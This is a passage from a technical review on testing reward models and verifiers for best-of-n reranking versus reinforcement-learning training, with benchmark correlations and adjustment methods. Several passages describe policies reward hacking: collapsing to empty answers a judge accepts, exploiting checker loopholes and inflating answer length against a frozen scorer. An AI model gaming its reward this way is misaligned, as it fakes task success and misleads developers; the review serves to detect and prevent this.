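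The gains over training on correct answers were small outside AMC, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained less. Dr. GRPO, which also uses only correct answers, scored 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than any row in the table. On a set of especially hard problems, the step scores didn't help the policy find more correct answers. The restricted sum and the unrestricted product were both right less than 2% of the time, although solutions from the restricted sum scored higher on a second process reward model, at 0.14 against 0.03.

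Normalisation again cancels any uniform shift or stretch of the scores, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. It doesn't protect against extra steps, which raise the sums of the steps before them. Even without padding, an early step's sum includes more scores than a late step's. If every solution in a group has three steps and each step scores 0.9, the sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, which normalise to +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training would then encourage the first step and discourage the last, although their scores are equal. Using the step scores only on failed groups limits how often this happens.

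Another option is to use step scores early in training and then remove them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on a video-editing agent. When the step scores kept a fixed weight, the outcome reward began to fall after update 30, and the trained agent ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when trained on outcomes alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 produced an agent that scored 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, fine cutting, that agent improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone.

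The timing may also matter because, as Gupta and Joshi note in their review, a fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as training changes the policy. Its scores are therefore most reliable at the start, when the policy also has the fewest correct answers to learn from.

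## Do benchmark scores predict success in either use?

Running *REWARDBENCH 2* takes about eight minutes for a typical scorer with 8 billion parameters. Training a policy on that scorer takes far longer, so developers would like to choose scorers by their benchmark scores. Several research groups have tested whether this works by using scorers with known benchmark scores for best-of-n, training or both. The scores predicted best-of-n results fairly well. In training, they separated terrible scorers from decent ones but were little help in choosing among the decent ones.

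### Best-of-16 with 113 scorers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-n. An open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, which cover mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and chat. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results over the seven tests.

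Scores on the benchmark's maths section also predicted best-of-16 results in both maths and coding, and scores on its factuality section had the highest correlation with the overall average.

The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy. With stronger policies, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of scorer made less difference. The correlation is therefore likely to be below 0.87 when a developer reranks a strong model's answers to easy prompts.

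### The same policy trained with PPO

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model using PPO with 17 of their own reward models. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint's average score on nine tests. The average before training was 54.1.

Nine of the 17 reward models were decent and matched the policy, meaning that they started from Tulu models and their preference data covered the same kind of prompts as the PPO training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but all nine trained policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the nine produced a slightly better policy (60.2) than the one with the highest (59.8), but it did worse in best-of-16 (48.0 against 52.4).

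The researchers deliberately weakened three other reward models by flipping preference labels in their training data. These models had benchmark scores of 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and the policies trained on them reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. A very low benchmark score was a useful warning of poor training results.

The remaining five scored well on the benchmark (65.8 to 72.6), but their policies reached only 54.5 to 58.5. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two were trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset. The next table compares reward models trained at the same learning rate for one pass through their data. Where two had the same recipe, it gives their average.

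| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.5 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Starting the reward model from Llama Instruct improved both the benchmark score and best-of-16, but it removed most of the gain from PPO. The mismatch with the policy seems small, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same base model. The Llama-based reward models could rank the Tulu policy's answers well, because best-of-16 used that same policy, and their weakness appeared only in training.

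Malik and colleagues did not establish the cause, and lowering the KL coefficient did not close the gap. In a separate test, they found that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do, but it is unclear how this would hold back a policy from another family. The policy may have found answers that the Llama-based reward models overrate, or it may have learned slowly; the final test scores are consistent with either explanation.

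Training only on Skywork data gave worse results in both uses, although it raised the benchmark score by six points. Skywork data mainly improves scores on the benchmark's safety section and its "focus" section, which tests whether a scorer prefers on-topic answers. The seven best-of-16 tests hardly measure either skill.

### Why 113 and 17 scorers are hard to compare

The PPO experiment was much smaller, and its scorers were less varied. The researchers considered only reward models that shared Tulu's tokenizer, because using one whose tokenizer differs from the policy's is complicated. A correlation of 0.87 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.91 with 113 independent scorers, but 0.67 to 0.95 with 17. Even the larger sample is probably less informative than its size suggests, because many of the 113 scorers are likely to be variants that the researchers trained themselves.

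The choice of scorers matters even more than their number. The published scores of the 17 reward models give these correlations with the benchmark:

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the three poor ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Decent and matched to the policy | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Leaving out three reward models turns a strong positive correlation with PPO results into a strong negative one. Neither figure describes the benchmark in general, because the positive one depends on reward models that no developer would use, and the negative one depends on how many mismatched reward models the researchers happened to include. The −0.26 is practically meaningless because the nine policies differ by at most 1.2 points. The correlation with best-of-16 is clearly positive in all three rows.

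The two experiments also used different sets of tests, and reporting the best PPO checkpoint hides any later decline from reward hacking.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. Malik and colleagues also ran the 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, on RM-Bench, which tests whether scorers notice subtle errors and ignore style, and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced PPE, which has one part based on human votes and another based on correct answers. These are the correlations for the 14 reward models that remain without the three poor ones:

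| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| *REWARDBENCH 2* | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correct answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |

A developer picking one of these 14 scorers for best-of-16 would have chosen well using scores from either part of PPE. For PPO, knowing which model each scorer was built from would have been more useful than knowing any of its benchmark scores.

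### Accuracy and lost quality

Training is harder to predict for reasons beyond a mismatch between scorer and policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed this mismatch by building everything from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as imperfect scorers, which gave 90 pairs.

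For every pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived when the policy was optimised with the imperfect scorer:

(quality with the imperfect scorer − starting quality) / (quality with the true scorer − starting quality)

They did this for best-of-n and for PPO without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between the imperfect scorer's accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. In both uses, scorers with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

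The difference between 0.75 and 0.61 is in the expected direction, but it is less certain than it would be with 90 independent pairs, because the pairs reuse the same ten reward models. These models differ mainly in how much label noise was in their training data. Public reward models also differ in data, size and biases, so the results of training on them may be harder to predict.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would reveal in an ideal case. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Let s be the share of a high score that reflects real quality, as in the earlier discussion of over-optimisation. They solved the relationship between s and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

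accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

At 65% accuracy, then, about 21% of a high score reflects real quality. The share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. If real scorers behaved like this, a developer would need to know only their accuracy.

The experiments did not fit the formula well. True quality hardly declined as best-of-n drew more samples when the reward model trained on clean labels served as the ground truth. When the ground truth was the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, true quality fell noticeably for nearly all the other scorers, including some with similar accuracy. Accuracy does not show whether a scorer's errors are harmless noise or errors that optimisation will exploit. Harm-aware accuracy and reward variance, discussed earlier, are meant to provide some of this missing information, but they also predict training results only partly.

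### Which test sets predict better?

Wen and colleagues varied the test set but kept the scorers and optimised policies the same. The table gives rank correlations between the scorers' results on each test set and the share of improvement that survived.

| Test | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench's own answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on answers from the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |
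| Accuracy on answers from Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy on one pair of answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best ranking measure with five answers per prompt | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Expected calibration error with five answers per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Of the answer sources tested, the policy's own answers gave benchmark scores that correlated most with PPO results but least with best-of-n results. Most of these differences are close to the margin of error. Calibration error barely predicted success in either use.

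The quality of the answers in each test pair mattered more than which model had written them. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the better answer came from the middle of the quality range and the worse one from near the bottom. It best predicted PPO results when the better answer came from the top and the worse one from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to optimisation strength, since PPO without a KL penalty moved the policy further towards high-quality answers than best-of-n did. If they are right, predicting the results of best-of-n with a very large n should also require a test with excellent answers.

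The kinds of prompts that predicted results also differed between the two uses. A scorer's accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with its best-of-n results in maths, but at only 0.15 with its PPO results in maths. Accuracy on safety prompts correlated more strongly with the PPO maths results, at 0.31. PPO updates one policy on all kinds of prompts together, so errors in one category can affect the others, while best-of-n handles each prompt separately. A developer can therefore test a reranker on only the kinds of prompts it will be used for, but this may not be enough for a training reward.

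Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs for a maths benchmark. They used 14 public scorers, including several process reward models. For each, they ran best-of-n on MATH-500 with up to 1,024 samples and plotted curves of the score and the actual accuracy. Their "degree of over-optimisation" is the area between the curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. It is zero when score and accuracy rise together.

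The table shows how much of the variation in this measure some of the designs explained, for two policies. "Rewritten" means GPT-4o turned a human solution into a detailed step-by-step one.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 3% | 1% |
| One rewritten | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 18% | 12% |
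| One rewritten | One from a random model | 82% | 60% |
| One rewritten | Three versions of one solution in different styles | 21% | 7% |
| One rewritten | Three from random models | 92% | 74% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 94% | 84% |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for maths, was almost useless. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a scorer could often recognise the correct solution by its length or style without checking the mathematics. The design improved greatly when both solutions came from language models and the wrong ones came from many different models. Changing only the style of a wrong solution added little.

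All the designs in the table count a scorer as right only if every correct solution scores above every wrong one. Kim and colleagues also tried giving a scorer credit for each pair it orders correctly, averaged over all the pairs. The strict rule predicted best-of-n results better, while the average was better for PPO. The design that explained more than 90% of the variation in over-optimisation explained about 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained more than 83%.

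This fits the theory, because best-of-n fails if a single wrong solution gets the top score, whereas a policy gradient uses all the scores. But with 14 scorers, the gap between 74% and 83% could be due to chance. The strict rule also had an advantage in predicting over-optimisation, which Kim and colleagues measured using best-of-n itself. Their follow-up tests on code and safety covered only best-of-n.

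Other benchmarks have begun to include comparisons of more than two answers, and Malik and colleagues list RMB and the correct-answer part of PPE among them. The RMB paper also relates the benchmark's scores to best-of-n results, while the PPE paper relates its benchmark's scores to training.

### Human votes after training

Frick and colleagues tested whether PPE could predict which reward models produce policies that people like. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored every answer. For each reward model and prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without a separate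 reward during training.

People cast 12,190 votes to rank the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The policy trained with the best reward model scored 1216, the untrained model 1178 and the policy trained with the worst reward model 1172. The 44-point gap between the best and worst means that people would prefer the better policy about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

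Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.77. It rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues emphasised the categories in which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ranking.

These correlations are high, but they come from only nine reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 would run from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and categories, so the highest correlation is probably an overestimate.

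The experiment also differed from reinforcement learning in two ways. The pairs depended only on how each reward model ranked the answers, so the gaps between scores had no effect. And all the answers came from the original model, so the reward models never had to score answers from a policy that had changed. Both differences make the experiment closer to best-of-16 than to PPO, which may be why accuracy was a good predictor. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different properties.

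This may also explain why matching the reward model to the policy seemed less important. The policy scored 1204 when trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is from a different model family, and 1176 when trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the policy's own family.

### The same scorer can succeed or fail

A benchmark gives each scorer one result, but training on the same scorer can end in different ways. Li and colleagues trained policies on maths problems with a judge that returned only right or wrong, in an experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's review. They ran the experiment ten times with different random seeds, and five runs collapsed, mostly because the policy began to write empty answers that the judge accepted. No benchmark score could have predicted which five would collapse. A single training run, which is often all that researchers have the budget for,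 is therefore a noisy measure of how good a scorer is.

A benchmark result also depends on which model wrote the test answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without access to reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. This verifier would look useful on a benchmark of weak models' answers. Static tests were also misleading for the fine-tuned maths verifier described earlier, which beat the original on fixed answers but did worse as a training reward.

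### A reward learned from demonstrations

Some scorers have worked in both roles. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used worked solutions by people or stronger models to train a scorer to recognise good reasoning, without an answer checker or human preferences. The positive examples were these expert solutions and policy solutions that reached the same answer. The negative examples were policy solutions that reached a different answer and expert solutions with errors added. Training alternated between the scorer and the policy, so the scorer could adapt as the policy changed.

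The method has three versions. The "sparse" version learns from a label on only the last token of each solution, the "interval" version from a label on every 15th token, and the "dense" version from a label on every token. Each of three language models was trained on each of three datasets, which covered school maths, general science and medicine. When the best version was chosen for each pairing of model and dataset, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of the nine pairings.

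They then used each scorer to rerank 16 answers from the policy it had trained. It did better than a random choice from the same answers in 26 of 27 cases. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Version | Accuracy after training | Accuracy with best-of-16 | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 68.6% | 71.1% | 2.4 points |
| Interval | 65.2% | 69.5% | 4.3 points |
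| Dense | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 63.9% without reranking. The sparse version was the best training reward but gave the smallest gain from reranking. In the most extreme case, training Qwen2.5-7B on school maths gave 38.4% accuracy with the dense version and 85.8% with the sparse version. Reranking with the dense scorer then added 17.4 points, the largest gain.

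The dense version's larger gain does not show that it was the better reranker, because each version reranked answers from a different policy. A policy that is right 38% of the time leaves far more room for improvement than one that is right 86% of the time. Even after its gain, the dense version reached only 55.7%. A fair comparison would have all three versions rerank the same answers.

Fanconi and colleagues used shared answers to test whether scorers transfer. They used interval scorers built from two other language models to rerank the answers of a Qwen2.5-7B model that had only had ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by up to 13 points, with gains in all 18 combinations, including those where the scorer had learned from a different dataset. So an interval scorer that had adapted to one policy during training could still rank another policy's answers. This doesn't show that it could also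 train that other policy, and the results for the Llama-based scorers in Malik and colleagues' experiment give reason to doubt it.

The next table compares the five studies.

| Study | Scorers | Result in selection | Result in training | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 in best-of-16, 17 in PPO | Correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark | Nearly equal for decent, matched scorers; much worse for mismatched ones | Few and hand-picked scorers in PPO; different tests for the two uses |
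| Wen and colleagues | 10, forming 90 pairs | Rank correlation of 0.75 with accuracy | Rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy (PPO) | Scorers differ mainly in label noise; pairs are not independent |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Strict ranking test predicts best | Average over pairs predicts best (PPO) | Main tests only in maths; over-optimisation measured with best-of-n |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Not compared with the benchmark | Correlation of 0.77 with accuracy on human votes (DPO) | Uses only the order of scores; best of many measures |
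| Fanconi and colleagues | 27 | Better than random choice in 26 of 27 cases | Better than ordinary fine-tuning in 7 of 9 cases (GRPO) | Scorers reranked different policies; scorers kept learning during training |

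## How should a scorer be tested and adjusted for its use?

Benchmarks are only a rough guide, particularly for training, so developers need to test a scorer with their own policy and prompts. A fixed set of outputs is enough to test it for selection, but testing it for training requires some training runs, because training changes the policy's outputs.

### Testing a scorer for selection

1. Sample from the model that will answer users, with the same kinds of prompts and the same settings. For best-of-16, this could be 64 outputs for each of a few hundred prompts.
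2. Score the outputs, and have someone who can't see the scores label them as right or wrong.
3. Plot the accuracy of the selected output against n, up to the n that users will get. Add the accuracy of a random choice and of a perfect choice for comparison.
4. Read the wrong outputs with the highest scores and look for anything they have in common.

Step 1 matters because a scorer can do well on a task that is easier than its intended use. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained scorers to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of a weaker model. The scorers achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 for answers to adults and 0.91 for answers to children. But when they were used to pick the best of 16 answers from the weaker model, a judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers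 suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

Not every output needs a label. If 64 outputs are ranked from lowest to highest score, the chance that output i has the highest score in a random draw of n is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(64, n), where C counts combinations. For n = 16, the highest-scoring output in the draw is one of the top ten overall 96% of the time, so the labels of those ten largely determine the estimate.

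The labels also need checking. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 answers that an earlier dataset had marked as wrong and found that eight were correct. They then filtered the dataset with language models, read 100 of the final judge's verdicts and found no errors, which shows with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate is below about 3%. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a false-accept rate above 1% in step 4 takes about 300 top-scoring outputs without an error.

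Dorner and colleagues' theorem and experiments support testing up to the intended n. The sample sizes suggested here are only a judgement about how much testing is practical.

### Testing a scorer for training

1. Sample groups of outputs from the starting policy, using the training prompts and the planned group size.
2. Apply the training algorithm's own normalisation to the scores. Measure their spread and ranking accuracy within each prompt, and count the groups in which every output has the same score.
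3. Label a sample of outputs, and estimate how often the scorer accepts wrong ones and rejects correct ones.
4. Score outputs that the policy rarely writes but could learn to write, such as empty replies, repeated steps and generic opening sentences.
5. Run a short pilot, and have an independent grader regularly rate some of the policy's outputs.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, calculate how many labels are enough for step 3. To estimate Youden's J within a relative error δ, with a chance of failure of at most η, it is enough to label

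2 log(4/η) / (δ² J²)

correct outputs and as many wrong ones. For a relative error of 20% and 95% confidence, that is about 340 of each if J is 0.8 and about 880 if J is 0.5. The formula is conservative, so smaller samples will often do.

The labelled outputs should come from the policy. El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and found that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested the same reward model on answers that language models had written to hard-to-verify problems. At a threshold where it rejected 38% of correct answers, it accepted 18% of wrong ones. The problems were also different, but a model's own mistakes are probably harder to spot than altered numbers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates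 on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automates step 4 by generating deceptive outputs and comparing a verifier's verdicts with those of a stricter one. A deliberately faulty maths verifier accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. A simple search for high-reward answers achieved an average reward of 0.97 from the faulty verifier, although only 15% of the answers were correct. These results show that the loopholes are easy to find, but not how fast a policy would learn to exploit them, because Ray didn't train a language model.

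Such a test should also count the outputs that the verifier can't parse. The open-source validator jsonschema accepted none of Ray's 80 faulty tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show that it can detect the faults.

A short pilot detects only fast failures. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, one policy settled on empty answers within about 170 steps, another began to exploit a logic checker around step 250, and the fine-tuned maths verifier described earlier failed around step 450. A 200-step pilot would have caught only the first, so the independent grader should keep checking throughout the main run. Several pilots are better than one, because if half of all runs collapse, a single pilot misses the problem half the time, while three all miss it only one time in eight.

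A high training reward can be a warning sign. When Zhu and Kang trained a model with its own wrong answers as references, its average reward was 2.5 times as high as with correct references, yet it was less likely to solve a problem within several attempts than before training. As noted earlier, a control run on random rewards is also useful.

Experiments support the individual steps, but no study has tested whether the whole procedure leads to better choices than a benchmark does.

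### An invented choice between two scorers

Suppose a policy answers correctly 30% of the time and gives an empty reply once in 1,000 attempts. Scorer X gives a high score to 60% of correct answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones, but scores empty replies above everything else. Scorer Y gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 16% of ordinary wrong ones, but a low score to empty replies. Best-of-n breaks ties at random, and training treats a high score as 1 and a low score as 0.

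The selection results and training gaps below follow from these rates. The pilot results are invented.

| Test | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best-of-4 | 60% | 58% |
| Accuracy of best-of-16 | 89% | 68% |
| Accuracy of best-of-64 | 87% | 68% |
| Training gap, group-normalised | 1.46 | 1.34 |
| Empty replies accepted | All | None |
| Reward before and after the pilot | 0.19, 0.95 | 0.35, 0.49 |
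| True accuracy before and after the pilot | 30%, 2% | 30%, 52% |

X is clearly better for best-of-16. It also has the larger training gap, so a developer who measured only its error rates would choose it for training too. The empty replies and the pilot show the danger of that choice. With 64 prompts and 16 outputs each, an update includes about one empty reply on average. Because empty replies are all identical, while correct solutions differ, training can quickly raise the probability of an empty reply.

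The developer should use X for reranking and Y for training. A rule that rejects empty replies might make X suitable for both, but the developer would then need to repeat the pilot to check whether the policy learns to exploit another flaw in X.

### How strong is the evidence for each adjustment?

Several adjustments might turn a good selector into a better training reward, and training can also be changed to suit selection.

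| Adjustment | Tested in experiments | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from the policy's own outputs | Spread and accuracy of the scorer's ratings | That this change alone improves training |
| Pairs made with best-of-n | Accuracy of the reward model | Any effect on the trained policy |
| Refitting the scorer during training | Frozen and refitted scorers in matched runs | The same benefit for large reward models |
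| Rechecking a rule's rejections with a model | Training with and without the recheck | Safety with stronger policies |
| Correcting gradients for error rates | Training with and without correction, with mixed results | That the gains come from removing noise |
| Training for the best of k outputs | Training on exact test results | Any benefit with an imperfect scorer |

### Preference data from the policy

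In Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment, reward models trained on more pairs from the policy's own outputs separated those outputs better and ranked them more accurately. Their accuracy on other models' outputs fell, so a scorer adjusted this way might be worse at reranking them.

A common way to make such pairs is to draw N outputs and label the best as chosen and a random other one as rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from these pairs. The mathematics is simplest if the rejected output is a separate draw from the policy. With unlimited data, the learned score is then

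r(y) = log(probability of y under best-of-N / probability of y under the policy) + constant

This score ranks all outputs correctly. KL-regularised training on it with β = 1 would, at its optimum, reproduce best-of-N exactly.

The spacing of the scores is less convenient for training. If individual outputs are rare, the score is roughly (N − 1) log F(y), where F(y) is the output's percentile. Group normalisation removes the factor N − 1. In a large group, the best output then gets an advantage of only +1, while an output at the 1st percentile gets −3.6. If the rejected output is instead the worst of N separate draws, the score is roughly (N − 1) log(F/(1 − F)), and outputs at the 99th and 1st percentiles get +2.5 and −2.5. Best-against-worst pairs might therefore help a policy learn more about excellent outputs, but this is an inference from the formulas, because Pukdee and colleagues didn't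 train any policies.

In practice, the chosen and rejected outputs come from the same N draws, so these formulas are only approximate, but they become more accurate as N grows.

Generating more outputs per pair (a larger N) widens the gaps between scores, which makes the order easier to learn, but it leaves few comparisons between middling outputs. In a synthetic test, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8 with 131,072 pairs, but a larger N did better with few pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, using a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated outputs. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are cheap.

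The quality of the outputs also matters. The gap between two outputs grows faster with N when the policy often produces outputs that fall between them. In a safety test, adding more low-scoring answers to the pool improved the reward model, while adding more high-scoring ones made it worse. Too many high-scoring answers also hurt in maths.

### Refitting the scorer as the policy changes

Wiliński and colleagues also used their scorer as a training reward. The scorer is a small classifier whose inputs are eight features of an answer, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using either a frozen classifier or one they regularly refitted to distinguish Qwen's latest answers from the GPT-5.1 demonstrations. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original.

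| Features | Starting policy | Frozen scorer | Refitted scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of the time before this training, so training against the frozen scorer with the length feature made it much worse. Its answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because the classifier had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations. With refitting, they stayed near 650 tokens. Removing the length feature worked almost as well as refitting, which suggests that refitting helped mainly by keeping the model from raising its score with longer answers.

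By the end of the frozen run, the scorer also nearly always rated the policy's answers above the demonstrations it had learned to prefer. Developers with trusted reference answers can check for this warning sign without collecting new labels.

Large reward models are harder to refit because they need new preference labels. Occasional access to a trusted verifier may not be enough either. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, training runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when an exact verifier was used every tenth step, but preventing collapse required using it every second step.

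### Combining a rule with a model

Huang and colleagues used a small model to recheck answers that a rule had rejected, which raised accuracy in mathematics by 2.3 points and added 25.7% to the training time. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rule recognised fewer than half of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar system, TinyV, that gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step.

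The second model's false accepts add to the rule's, so developers should test the combined verifier for loopholes like those the policy exploited in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned version.

Tao and colleagues combine the two differently in a method called HERO. The rule sorts outputs into accepted and rejected sets, and a reward model ranks those within each set. Rejected outputs might get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so the reward model can never place a rejected output above an accepted one. On hard-to-verify maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 66.3% when trained with HERO, 57.1% with the rule alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone.

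The narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence only when a group contains both accepted and rejected outputs. If the rule rejects every output in a group and the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the division scales up rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 to the same spread as in a mixed group, and the reward model's scores alone determine the update. This can help when the rule has missed correct answers, but on problems the policy can't solve, it trains the policy on how the reward model scores wrong answers.

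For reranking, a hybrid works only if the rule doesn't need the correct answer. Software tests qualify, but comparison with an answer key usually doesn't.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

Random errors shrink the expected push on each output by a factor of J. El Mansouri and colleagues try to undo this by replacing the verifier's 0/1 reward r with

(r − F) / (T − F)

where T and F are its true and false positive rates. The average corrected reward is exactly 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. They estimated the rates on labelled examples and trained two small models using Dr. GRPO, the variant without division by the standard deviation. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points, with the largest gain from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, it rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points.

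These gains may not come from removing noise. Subtracting the group mean removes F from the formula and leaves (r − mean) / J. Since the experiments used the same error rates for all prompts, the correction multiplied every advantage by the same number, 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. A higher learning rate with a weaker KL penalty would have the same effect. With artificial errors, one corrected run reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on error-free rewards. Removing noise is unlikely to explain this, but larger steps could. A fair test would tune the learning rate and the KL coefficient for the uncorrected runs as well.

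The researchers note that ordinary GRPO cancels the correction completely, so they also replaced GRPO's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. With one reward model, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1%. But a run with only the cancelled correction scored 72.8%, although it should have matched the uncorrected run's 76.5%. This 3.7-point difference suggests that random variation between runs could account for the 2.6-point improvement.

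Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, by Cai and colleagues, that requires knowing only how often the verifier rejects correct answers. A second, smaller verifier can estimate this rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. When the main verifier wrongly rejected certain formats, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

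Zhu and Kang found that this gradient correction failed when half of the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even though they gave it the true error rates. It also failed on a real dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its examples by hand, found errors in 62% of them, and fixed those errors. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 points lower accuracy than training on the fixed version. When they applied the gradient correction to the original examples, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points.

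The correction assumes that a verifier's errors are random. If a prompt's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct output and accepts one particular mistake, so J is negative for that prompt. A correction based on average error rates can't reverse the sign of the update for individual prompts, so developers should repair the reference answers before applying the correction.

### Training for the best of k outputs

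If a system will pick the best of several outputs, training can aim for that directly. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, train a policy to increase max@k, the average highest score among k outputs. They give each output credit in proportion to the average highest score over all sets of k sampled outputs that include it.

For four outputs with scores 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, this gives the following advantages:

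| Score | Ordinary advantage | Average highest score in pairs | Advantage for max@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.28 | 0.63 | −0.78 |
| 0.3 | −0.47 | 0.63 | −0.78 |
| 0.6 | +0.34 | 0.73 | −0.11 |
| 1 | +1.42 | 1.00 | +1.67 |

Ordinary training encourages the second-best output, while max@2 slightly discourages it.

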